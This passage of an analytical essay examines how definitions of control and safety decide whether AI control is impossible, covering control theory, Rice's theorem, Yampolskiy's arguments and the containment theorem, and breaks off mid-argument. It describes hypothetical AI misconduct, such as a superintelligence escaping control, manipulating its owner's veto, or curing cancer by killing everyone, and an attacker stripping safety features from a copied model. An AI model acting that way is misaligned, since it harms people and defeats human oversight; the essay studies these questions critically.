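# What "control" and "safety" mean in AI alignment, and how the definitions decide whether AI control is impossible

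## What control, safety and impossibility mean

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) act as people intend. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about whether people can control an AI much more capable than themselves. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that they cannot. The same paper describes a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe as "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". These claims are compatible because the first is about a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that keeps rewriting and improving itself, while the second is about a small fixed program whose source code an engineer can read in full.

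Other disagreements are harder to sort out because two authors may discuss the same system but mean different things by control. One may mean the power to bring about any outcome, while the other means only that certain disasters never happen, or that they stay unlikely while the system is in use. The first author can then correctly prove that control is impossible, even if the second builds a system that is controlled by their own definition.

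The word "impossible" is also ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes, noticed that people use it both for a mathematical proof from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims to prove impossibility in the first sense. But a proof holds only under its axioms and definitions, so what someone has proved about AI control depends on what they meant by "control".

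### General definitions

A useful starting vocabulary comes from Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of more than forty results and conjectures about what AI, or people dealing with AI, cannot do. A system, in their terms, is any non-empty part of the universe, and a state is the condition the universe is in. Out of all possible states, a system A wants some and not others. Three definitions follow:

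- A *controls* B if A can influence B so that the world ends up in the states A wants.
- A is *safe* if the world never leaves the states A wants.
- A *catastrophic outcome* for A is a state from which there is no way back to the states A wants.

Engineers call the set of acceptable states the safe set. "A" might be one user, a company or humanity, and the choice matters because a state that suits a company may not suit anyone else. Control here is an ability, while safety is a fact about what happens, so either can occur without the other. A passenger on a well-run railway is safe but has no control over the train, and Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that people in full control often make unsafe choices.

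They deliberately leave "influence" and "want" loosely defined, and mention Yampolskiy's four types of control, which range from literal obedience to an AI that decides for itself what is best for a person.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the phrase "control problem". *Don't worry about superintelligence*, an essay that disputes Bostrom's alarm, quotes his definition of the problem as how to control what the superintelligence would do. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to the book, divides the control problem into two principal-agent problems, in which one party has to get another to act faithfully on its behalf. A sponsor has to control the people who build the system, and the builders have to control the system.

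Later writers have defined the control problem in many ways, and Yampolskiy collects more than thirty published definitions of it and closely related problems. Some concern the AI's motives (it "won't want to do bad things"). Others concern obedience, people's ability to regain control of a situation after the normal means of instruction have failed, or whether humans keep their supremacy and autonomy. An AI could meet some of these definitions but not others. For example, a kindly system that ran the world well but ignored every instruction would have the right motives without being obedient. Yampolskiy himself defines the problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while still benefiting from a superior intelligence, so a solution must provide control, safety and benefit together.

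Brcic and Yampolskiy define an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim". That qualification matters in their table of results, where many entries include a note on the conditions of the proof. The entry for the uncontrollability of AI, which cites Yampolskiy's own argument, is marked "not rigorous" and has the note "under degenerate conditions".

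### Controllability and safety in control theory

Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, has had an exact definition of controllability for decades, but most people writing about AI mean something different by "control".

Take a system whose state at step t is a list of numbers x(t). At each step an operator chooses an input u(t), and the next state follows from the rule

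x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The matrix A describes how the system changes without input. B describes which of the numbers the input directly affects, and how strongly. The system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some finite sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other.

For a state made of two numbers there is a quick test. Start from zero. After one step the state is B u(0), and after two steps it is AB u(0) + B u(1). So every state within two steps' reach is some amount of B plus some amount of AB. If B and AB point in different directions, suitable amounts of each will reach any point in the plane. If they lie along one line, the system never gets off that line, however many more steps the operator takes. The rank of the matrix [B, AB] is the number of independent directions it contains, and the system is controllable exactly when the rank is 2. (A state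 of n numbers needs B, AB and so on up to the nth such column, and a rank of n. A starting point other than zero only adds a known shift, which the inputs can make up for.)

Now let A = [[1,1],[0,1]] and B = [1,0]. Written out, this is

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t)

Here AB is [1,0], the same as B, so the rank is 1 and the system is uncontrollable. This is because no input affects x₂, which keeps its starting value. But suppose safety only requires both numbers to stay between −1 and 1. If they start in that range, an operator can keep this uncontrollable system safe forever by setting u = −x₂ at every step. Neither number then changes, and the input never exceeds 1 in size.

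A system with a single state variable shows the opposite case. Let x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t). If inputs can be any size, the system is fully controllable. It passes the rank test, and u = −2x sends the state to zero in one step. But suppose inputs are limited to between −1 and 1, and the safe set runs from −10 to 10. If the state starts at 2 and the operator pushes it down as hard as the limit allows, it goes 2, 3, 5, 9, 17. Even then, the distance above 1 doubles at every step, so nothing could have prevented the exit. The outcome is also catastrophic in Brcic and Yampolskiy's sense, because there is no way back from 17. The exit was already unavoidable at 2, well inside the safe set, because an operator can stay safe indefinitely only from states between −1 and 1.

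A fully controllable system can leave the safe set even with unlimited inputs, which the rank test assumes but the previous example did not allow. Take the same A and box as in the uncontrollable system, but let the input act on the second number, so that B = [0,1]. Then AB = [1,1] and the rank is 2, so the system is controllable. If it starts at the corner where both numbers equal 1, then at the next step x₁ is 1 + 1 = 2, outside the box, whatever the input, because the input takes two steps to affect x₁. This exit is not catastrophic, because applying u = −2 and then u = 1 returns the system to the box at the second step, and it can stay there.

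Neither controllability nor safety implies the other. Controllability requires that every state be reachable, including states nobody wants. It does not restrict what happens along the way or require that the system be able to stay in the state it reaches. Showing that people can steer an AI into any state, given enough time, would therefore not show that they can keep it safe. Safety requires only that the system stay among the acceptable states, so a proof that people cannot steer an AI into every state would leave open whether they can keep it out of the bad ones.

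The companion notion to controllability is observability, which means that a system's inputs and outputs together are enough to work out its full state. In the uncontrollable system above, an instrument that reads only x₂ never reveals x₁. An instrument that reads x₁ reveals both numbers after two readings, because any change in x₁ that did not come from the input must have come from x₂. Under the textbook definitions, a system can be controllable without being observable, so Brcic and Yampolskiy's statement that state controllability is impossible without observability is too strong. The last system, with B = [0,1], stays controllable even when the only instrument reads x₂ and x₁ is invisible. The right sequence of inputs still exists, but an operator who does not know the starting state cannot pick it out.

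### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Many of the proofs in the AI literature come from computer science rather than control theory and depend on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

Some programs finish, such as one that prints a word and ends. Others, such as one that keeps returning to its first line, run until someone stops them. The halting problem is to determine from a program's text and input whether it will ever stop. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, since a program still running after a year could stop the next day or never. A solution would be a checker that examines the text and input and always gives the correct answer in a finite time.

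Turing proved that no such checker exists. The modern version of the argument starts by supposing that someone has built a perfect one. A programmer could then write a program G that runs the checker on G's own text, loops for ever if the verdict is "stops", and stops if the verdict is "runs for ever". The checker is wrong about G in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect.

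A yes-or-no question of this sort is *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. People can still often prove whether a particular program stops. Software tools have automatically proved that parts of Windows device drivers always finish their work. These tools get around Turing's result by allowing a third answer, "unknown", and the hard part of building them is making that answer rare.

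The difficulty also arises with programs that don't refer to themselves. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide whether to let submitted programs run, under the rule that no program may ever "open the safe". One submission checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture dates from the eighteenth century and was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed all its tests, which ran for up to a million steps. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

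Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result from stopping to nearly everything else about a program's behaviour. No algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what the program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and what a program computes is the output it gives for each input, however the code is written. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it squares each number it receives. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a simple search can check.

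The proof shows how a perfect test for the property could be used to test whether programs halt. Suppose there were a perfect test for squaring programs, and someone wants to know whether a program P ever stops. They write a new program that takes in a number, runs P, and then returns the square of the number. The new program squares numbers if P stops and returns nothing if P runs forever, so the squaring test would reveal whether P stops. No test can do this for every P, so a perfect squaring test can't exist. The same method works for other behaviours, and one well-known argument about superintelligence applies it to harming people.

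*The Two Boundaries* (2026) gives two conditions for Rice's theorem to apply to real AI. The programs being checked must come from a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation, and the rule must concern a non-trivial property of behaviour. According to the paper, virtually every deployed AI system meets the first condition, because people write AI agents in Python and similar languages. Those languages are Turing-complete, but Rice's theorem only rules out a single checker that works for every program in a language. It doesn't determine whether a company can prove that the one agent it has written is safe. The theorem matters most when the checker must handle any program it is given, as when an AI keeps writing new code and something has to approve each piece before it runs.

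### Four questions for any impossibility claim

All of these results depend on what exactly someone has asked for. Four questions bring it out:

1. Which systems does the claim cover?
2. Which outcomes must people secure?
3. With what certainty?
4. For how long?

A *strong* definition of control or safety requires it to hold for every system and every outcome, with certainty and no time limit. A *weak* definition requires less on at least one of these points. If even a weak definition can't be met, neither can any definition that adds to its requirements, so an impossibility proof rules out more when its definition requires less. Conversely, a system that meets a strong definition also meets the weaker ones.

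Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper is a good test case because its initial requirements are all strong. It must judge every program in a language that can express any computation, ensure that none ever opens the safe, and support every verdict with machine-checkable evidence, all with no limit on running time. Pérez-Acle proves that no finite rulebook admits all the safe programs and no unsafe ones.

**Which systems.** Suppose the gatekeeper accepts only programs made of two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. Every such program is safe and easy to recognise, so the gatekeeper is never wrong. A less drastic restriction lets programs do anything but gives them only m bits of memory. Such a program can be in at most 2^m different states. If it runs for 2^m steps without opening the safe, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever and never open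 the safe. Whether a program will open the safe is undecidable in general, but decidable under this restriction. Deciding it may still be impractical, because with only 100 bits of memory the number of steps has 31 digits. Pérez-Acle proves that any always-correct checker needs roughly this many steps on some programs.

**Which outcomes.** Whether control is possible depends on which outcomes it requires. When x₂ starts at 1 in the uncontrollable system from the control-theory example, it is impossible to steer the system to the point where both numbers are zero, but easy to keep it in the box. For programs, the form of the rule determines what watching can prove. Anyone who keeps watching a program will eventually see any violation of "never opens the safe", but no finite amount of watching can prove that the program will never open it. For "every customer eventually gets an answer", no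 finite record can in general prove either that a program complies or that it does not. If the rule is "publishes a signed statement before acting", a finite record can confirm that the program has followed it, and later behaviour cannot undo that.

A rule about the text, such as "contains no instruction to open the safe", is even easier to check, and any program that passes it is safe. But the gatekeeper also rejects harmless programs that contain the instruction but never run it. Pérez-Acle measured this effect on all possible models of three to five states, toy systems small enough to classify exactly. The text rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models at three states and 47.3% at five.

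**Certainty.** A gatekeeper that may answer "don't know", and that rejects every program it gives that answer for, avoids the impossibility without ever admitting an unsafe program. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, runs one kind of extension program only if its checker can prove the program safe. Pérez-Acle exhaustively ran 483,641 very short programs, and cautious methods like this issued certificates under the safety rule for 98.2% of them, with no mistakes.

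Accepting a few mistakes also helps, at least with ordinary programs. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step trial run wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs at the greatest length tested, but trials of 128 steps or more missed none. These results offer little reassurance about advanced AI, because random programs are not designed to fool a checker, and Pérez-Acle is clear that the obstacle lies in programs that are. Letting the checker flip coins does not help. If it were right at least two times in three on *every* program, including those designed to fool it, an ordinary checker could work out the majority verdict over all possible coin flips and always be right, which is impossible. The checker has to be allowed to be wrong about some programs, and whether that is tolerable depends on which programs an AI will produce.

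Brcic and Yampolskiy make a similar distinction for the field as a whole. They hold that 100% guarantees are unattainable but probabilistic ones are attainable, and then ask how much is enough. Yampolskiy himself answers that when the survival of humanity is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

Whether control is possible depends partly on how long it must last. In the doubling example, an operator who starts at 2 stays in the safe set for three steps, at 3, 5 and 9, but leaves it on the fourth. Similarly, whether a program will open the safe within an hour is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sealed-off copy of the machine and see. No method that is always right can be much faster, and Turing's trick again shows why. A program can run the gatekeeper's method on its own text, and if the verdict comes early, it has time to do the opposite.

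For an AI that changes itself, the duration of a safety guarantee is hard to separate from its scope, since next year's system may be a different program from today's. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses about as strong a definition as anyone has proposed. (AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) A verifier must never be wrong, must recognise every safe system, must do so in a feasible amount of computing time, and must issue a certificate that still holds after the system has modified itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can do this. The paper accepts that someone may verify one fixed system at one moment, but denies that an algorithm can tell in general whether the certificate will still hold after the next modification. It gives the same reply to proposals to keep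 AI finite and guaranteed to halt, because checking one finite configuration does not cover the next one.

Rice's theorem does not by itself establish Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. For example, a program that replaces itself every day with a version returning a number one larger keeps changing what it computes, yet it is easy to prove that it will never open a safe. Nobody has such a proof for an AGI, but the theorem does not rule out building a particular AGI that comes with one.

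## Complete control: the argument that control and safety exclude each other

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued since at least 2020 that nobody can build a superintelligence that is both safe and under human control. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the journal version of his 2020 paper, he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Never building a superintelligence doesn't solve this problem, because humanity would go without the benefits.

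He defines being in control as having "the final say in what the system does or doesn't do". He also wants people to be able to set the system up however they like, such as by giving it any moral code or final goal, holding its IQ between 70 and 80, or removing its ability to drive. This definition is already strong, and he adds that control must be certain and permanent.

### The case for impossibility

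Yampolskiy analyses only what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that cryptographers also plan for the worst case, that anyone who can control the hardest system can control easier ones, that technical progress will eventually force people to face the hardest system, and that they may get only one attempt. These are good reasons to focus on the worst case when looking for a solution, but a proof that the hardest system can't be controlled doesn't show that easier ones can't be. He leaves most of the easier cases to future work, and accepts that people can make narrow AI safe because it has a finite range of choices.

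He next argues that people who call the AI control problem solvable should have to show it. Computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't known to be unsolvable before they spend money on it, yet he could find no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that this one has a solution. SciTechDaily reported the same finding from his 2024 book. Putting the burden of proof there seems fair, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable, and early in the 2022 paper he says that nobody knows its status "with any degree of confidence". He also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of how hard it is.

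His argument that most clearly concerns AI is about the gap in intelligence. He sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. He argues that a mechanism for controlling a superintelligence would have to be at least as smart as the superintelligence, so it would need a controller of its own, and so on without end. This regress assumes that a controller must be at least as smart as what it controls, which he states but doesn't prove. A person can check a finished sudoku that they could never have solved. It is much less clear that people could check a superintelligence's plans in the same way, and he has reason to doubt it.

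None of this is yet a proof. For that he divides control into four types and tries to show that each one fails.

### Four ways to stop a car

A passenger in a self-driving car says "Please stop the car!" What happens next depends on the type of control:

- Under *explicit* control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. It takes orders almost literally, as he says assistants like Siri do.
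- Under *implicit* control it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. It has some common sense but is still trying to follow the command.
- Under *aligned* control it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and pulls over at the first rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control it doesn't wait for a command. It stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

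Each type leaves more to the AI's judgement than the one before. He also considers a fifth type, in which a person and an AI merge into a cyborg, but he expects the human brain to become a bottleneck as the AI half improves, and eventually to have no part in the decisions.

Yampolskiy claims that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty" under any of the four types of control. His proof starts with explicit and delegated control, and then treats the other two types as mixtures of them.

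### The order "Disobey!"

He argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on "This sentence is false". Someone orders the AI, "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to do as it was told. Either way, it is not under explicit control.

An AI is explicitly controlled if it fulfils every order it receives. It fulfils the order "Disobey!" exactly when it does not fulfil that order. Nothing the AI could do meets this condition, so no AI is explicitly controlled.

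The reasoning is valid, but it uses no facts about AI. A sergeant who shouts "Disobey!" at a private gets the same result, and nobody concludes that sergeants can't control privates. The same holds for a person who gives themselves the order. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge in their 2021 survey that the proof covers any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and also rules out self-control. They call this counter-intuitive and take it as a sign that the idea of explicit control needs more work. The note beside the proof in their table, "under degenerate conditions", means orders that refer to and contradict themselves. According to the survey, the proof shows only that explicit control is impossible, and whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible is still open. The journal paper, published a year later, again claimed a proof for all four kinds of control.

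The paradox disappears if explicit control only has to cover orders that some behaviour could fulfil. Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from impossible orders such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because "Disobey!" is the only one the AI would break by following it. This difference doesn't matter for control. In both cases, nothing the AI could do would give the person what they asked for, so they lose nothing if it replies that it can't. If the speaker only meant "ignore my last order", the AI can ignore that order.

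An AI can't always tell which orders are impossible. For example, it can fulfil the order "Tell me the step at which program P stops" only if P stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every P. But the AI can avoid the paradox by refusing any order that it can't show to be possible. People's control is then incomplete, because the AI will refuse some orders that it could have carried out.

The paradox has nothing to do with safety, although Yampolskiy presents it as a proof against *safe* explicit control. An AI that froze on hearing "Disobey!" would probably hurt nobody. A simpler argument shows that total obedience and guaranteed safety exclude each other. If someone gives a harmful order, an AI that carries out every order will carry it out, and an AI that is certain never to cause harm has to refuse. Yampolskiy relies on something like this when he says that people give malevolent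 orders, and Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, his short popular version, points out that human drivers crash their cars all the time. Orders can also go wrong when the speaker means well. In Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021), a podcast interview, he gives the example of an AI that is told to cure cancer and does so by killing everyone.

This argument is sound, but it proves less than the title of his case suggests. In the doubling system of the previous section, an operator with unlimited inputs can send the state to 17, far outside the safe set, and can also hold it at zero forever. That operator has complete control, and the system is safe as long as they use that control sensibly. Nobody can have both the power to cause a disaster and a guarantee that no one will ever use it. An AI that refused only catastrophic orders would leave people in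 charge of everything else.

He replies that either the AI resists malicious people, in which case everyone else loses control of it too, or it obeys them. But an AI need not treat everyone alike, just as a bank vault opens for some people and not others. He would answer that vaults get robbed, and that a controlled AI would have to withstand hackers, incompetent users and insiders. That is true, but it changes the argument from a claim that control and safety contradict each other to a claim that no security is perfect.

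### Letting the AI decide

At the other extreme, Yampolskiy argues that delegated control gives people neither control nor safety. His main example is Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown into the people we wish we were. He says present humanity would not accept this improved humanity's values, so the AI would have to rewire present people or replace them, leaving them neither in control nor safe. The improved humanity might even decide that it is wrong to bring anyone into existence, and choose extinction.

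The weak point is the step from following improved people's wishes to replacing present people, which holds only if the improved people would want that. They might instead want H₀ left to develop at its own pace, just as an adult who knows far more than a child can still want the child to have a childhood. Yampolskiy has described a way the proposal could go badly, but he hasn't shown that it must. His objection also covers only this one proposal, and not systems that don't extrapolate anybody's values, such as a car that drives its owner to the gym.

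He also makes the more general argument that an ideal advisor must have values that differ from ours, because one with the same values would not be very useful, and that as long as the values differ we are neither safe nor in control. The first half of this argument is wrong. A doctor and a patient can both want the patient to recover, and the doctor is useful because she knows which drug to prescribe. A superintelligence could likewise share people's goals and be better at achieving them. Whether anyone knows how to build such a system is a separate question.

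Whether delegation removes control depends on how control is defined. He told Clearer Thinking that people who delegate may be happy with the AI's decisions but are "definitely not in control by definition". That is right if control means making the decisions. But his own test was who has the final say, and a passenger who arrives at the gym and says "take me home" still has it if the car takes them home, but not if it ignores the request. Both cars fit his description of delegated control, because the four types describe how an AI chooses what to do and don't specify whether anyone can overrule it.

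He is aware of the difference. In the same interview he also worries that handing over power "may be a one-way change", and the 2022 paper calls for an "undo" button in case putting AI in charge turns out badly. Yudkowsky's proposal had no such button, since he expected a last decision after which the programmers would play no special role. So the argument works best against delegation that people can't take back, because if they can take it back, they still have a veto even though they no longer direct the AI.

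A veto could still become worthless. Yampolskiy points out that a much smarter system that consults its owner also controls the facts the owner sees, and he compares this to propaganda that guides voters to a particular choice. If the system can always get a passenger to agree to go to the gym, the passenger's veto has no effect. This is a good reason to distrust delegation to a superintelligence, but whether the veto becomes worthless depends on what the system is like and isn't true by definition.

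### The types in between

Yampolskiy's proof covers implicit and aligned control in a single paragraph. He says both fall between the two extremes and trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either". He concludes that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

Even if both extremes fail, something between them may work, just as a shower that is freezing at one end of the dial and scalding at the other may have a comfortable setting in the middle. A reader made this objection on the forum LessWrong, where von Wendt and Ellen had published a summary of the paper. The reader agreed that controlling a superintelligence poses severe problems, but complained that the argument takes two extreme cases and gives no support for ruling out the rest. The car example supports the objection, because the implicitly controlled car delays obedience by a few seconds to stop on the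 shoulder and is much safer than the one that stops in traffic.

To support the trade-off, he sketches two curves that show human control falling and AI autonomy rising as a system becomes more capable, and he says that more autonomy is the same thing as less safety. His version for Daily Philosophy is more careful, because he grants there that a more capable AI is also better able to keep people safe. He allows that people could settle at some point along the curves, giving up some capability for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

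After that concession, the impossibility claim depends on the word "guaranteeing". The car on the shoulder might misjudge the traffic, so its safety isn't 100% certain, but neither is a human chauffeur's. Brcic and Yampolskiy's finding that these types remain open therefore fairly describes the proof's result. Yampolskiy's insistence on certainty is a claim about how much control people need, which the proof doesn't cover.

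Yampolskiy also draws on theorems from many fields, including Rice's theorem and two results from the study of regulators, Ashby's law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem. He argues that if controlling AI requires solving a problem known to be unsolvable, then AI control is unsolvable too. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, an essay he co-wrote, applies this argument to the tools that control would need. People would have to explain an AI's choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. This version of the argument is an improvement because it doesn't depend on the "Disobey!" order.

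But the inference works only if control needs these tools in the perfect form that the theorems rule out. A programmer can't predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than she does, but she can make sure that it never plays an illegal one. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that the proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable doesn't exclude imperfect but precise enough predictions, and they ask how much predictability would be sufficient. Haider's paper on AI containment, however, defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, so the chess program fails the definition because its moves can't be predicted.

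### A perpetual safety machine

In September 2026 Yampolskiy restated his position on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), and said he was trying to publish additional proofs of it. He now compares controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says people are trying to build a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable it becomes and whoever attacks it, and he doesn't believe complex software can do that.

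*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how experts argue about AI risk, sets out an earlier podcast version of this argument as numbered premises. AI systems will keep learning and eventually modify themselves. There is no second chance after an existential disaster. Guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever made, bug-free, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more, which nobody has done. A self-modifying system can also store parts of its code elsewhere, so a guarantee about the system no longer covers everything it runs.

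Comparing safe software to a perpetual motion machine assumes that safe software is impossible rather than showing it. Physicists can reject every perpetual motion machine without looking at its design because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, but no known law rules out safe software. The record of software bugs is evidence for the claim, but most bugs aren't catastrophic, so a program could have bugs, such as misprinting dates, and never cause a catastrophe.

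His point about permanence is stronger. If each self-modification carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 modifications is about 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty as modifications continue. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each modification, the total chance of disaster never exceeds 2%, however many modifications follow. In a 2006 message that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that an impossibility proof would have to rule out this sort of case by showing that no AI can modify itself many times with "bounded low cumulative failure probability". Neither the paradox nor the software record proves that, but nobody has shown how to make the risk shrink either.

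Yampolskiy is well known for putting the odds that AI will cause human extinction above 99%. When Hagens asked whether he had changed this figure, he explained that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", much as someone might put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero. The figure therefore expresses his view that control is impossible rather than an ordinary forecast of extinction. Extinction doesn't follow from that view alone, because the 2022 paper says that losing control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". In the interview he connects the two by saying that it is only a question of time before an uncontrolled superintelligence "decides to do something with us".

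His recommendations have become stricter, while his conclusion has changed less. The summary by von Wendt and Ellen recommended considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, along with more safety research, because the more effort people make, the safer they can make AI. In 2026 he told The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough and that general superintelligence should be permanently banned. He would keep narrow tools, such as a system that only folds proteins. He thinks existing safety measures make AI "safer, not safe" and give people more time.

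### Every design and every AI

In 2008, before Yampolskiy made his claim, Yudkowsky replied to a similar one, that friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint in its code. He wrote that such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and a single counterexample refutes it. It also covers human minds, some of which "are nice and wish they were nicer". Yampolskiy quotes the passage and agrees that people should study the problem in detail before declaring it unsolvable.

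The reply doesn't show that safe AI is possible, and Yudkowsky allowed that it might be beyond human ability. The reply also doesn't rule out impossibility proofs, since Turing's proof covers every halting checker that anyone could write, however it is built. Yampolskiy's conclusion is just as broad ("no such design is possible"), but the only step of his proof that works regardless of design is the "Disobey!" order, which works equally well on people.

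Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy apply different standards to the human example. Yampolskiy said in the 2026 interview that "we could never create a safe human". Even with morals, ethics and lie detectors, employees steal data and spouses cheat. Yudkowsky's point needs only one mind that is in fact good, while Yampolskiy wants a guarantee, so both can be right. Yampolskiy adds that people have coped with unsafe humans because nobody is much more powerful than everyone else, and a group can restrain one person. These conditions would no longer hold with something "a million times smarter". Unlike the paradox, this is a reason to worry about AI in particular. It makes control look unlikely, but it doesn't prove that every design fails.

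Yampolskiy also quotes a theorem that Dustin Juliano published in 2016, which says that the "global" control problem, keeping *every* advanced AI from escaping human control, has no solution. Juliano offers two proofs. In the first, an attacker takes an AI program that its makers have proved safe. If the program is encrypted, the attacker runs it in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and copies the instructions as they appear. The attacker then removes the safety features and distributes the result so widely that nobody can recall it. In the second, someone independently discovers an equally capable AI without safety features and distributes that.

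Yampolskiy's thesis is that no superintelligence can be controlled, whereas Juliano's theorem is that people can't ensure that all advanced AIs are controlled. Juliano's first proof starts from a provably safe AI, which remains safe after someone releases an altered copy, so the proof doesn't support the claim that such an AI couldn't exist. Yampolskiy includes the theorem in a list of other people's arguments that he introduces by noting their "absence of proof or rigor".

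As a proof, Juliano's argument also assumes its most important step, that someone gets hold of the program and spreads it. Tight security or control over the computers that run advanced AI might prevent that. The argument does show that safety features inside one program can't stop people from making or running a different one, so a developer could solve the control problem for its own AI without solving the one Juliano describes. This limit is a practical problem for anyone who releases a model openly. In the 2026 interview, Yampolskiy described open-source models as "giving intelligence weapons to psychopaths".

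## Safety as something an algorithm must decide for every program

A better-known impossibility proof comes from the theory of computation. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, because no program can always tell in advance whether another program will do harm. They define a machine as containable only if some algorithm can correctly sort everything the machine might do into harmful and harmless.

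### The containment theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). The machine is *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm people, "and allows it otherwise". They express this with two functions:

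- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D). It disables the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

The functions are stricter than the definition in words. A strategy that acts on reasons to predict harm could miss a harm that nobody had reason to predict, but Harm(R, D) must give the right answer in finite time for every program and every input. The paper assumes that a precise definition of harm already exists, so the result doesn't depend on any disagreement about what counts as harm.

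The proof uses a third program, HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I for it, and does two things:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

Running T harms nobody, because T has no connection to the outside world. HarmHumans() starts only if T halts. So HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I.

Now suppose someone has a correct Harm function and wants to know whether T halts on I. They compute Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)), which returns TRUE if T halts and FALSE if it never does. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. So no correct Harm function exists, and Control can't work without one.

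So far this result concerns checking programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that, because the machine and the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate any program, D must include any input such a program could take, and R's programming language must contain HarmHumans(). They conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

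The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program is too weak to support a conclusion about every superintelligence. A machine could run whatever program it receives and switch on a green light if the program halts. No algorithm can predict for every program whether the light will come on. But the machine never calls HarmHumans(), and the proof assumes that just running T is harmless, so this machine is harmless on every input. The ability to run any program makes harm undecidable only if the machine might also do harm depending on the program's result. Some superintelligences might meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't show that all of them must.

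### Blocking all harm and allowing everything harmless

Control has to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem shows that no algorithm can do both for every program. Doing only one is trivial, because an algorithm can simply block every run or allow every run.

The paper's definition of containment requires letting harmless behavior through as well as stopping harm. A superintelligence sealed in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, with nobody able to communicate with it, would be contained in the ordinary sense of the word but fails this definition, because the cage also stops everything harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this option and object that it would give up the enormous benefits of the AI. They also quote Yampolskiy's 2012 advice never to let an AI out of its box "regardless of circumstances", a policy that a computer could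 carry out with one line of code.

A less drastic checker would spend up to, say, an hour looking for a proof that running R on D harms nobody. It would allow the run if it found one in time and block it otherwise. This checker always finishes, and it never allows a harmful run as long as its rules of proof are sound. Given HaltHarm, it allows the run only if it can prove within the hour that T never halts. The halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from building this checker, but it would need a definition of harm and a model of the world good enough to prove things about, and nobody has either.

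Pérez-Acle proves that any cautious checker of this kind blocks some harmless programs, and shows how to write one such program, Q. Q runs the checker on Q's own text.

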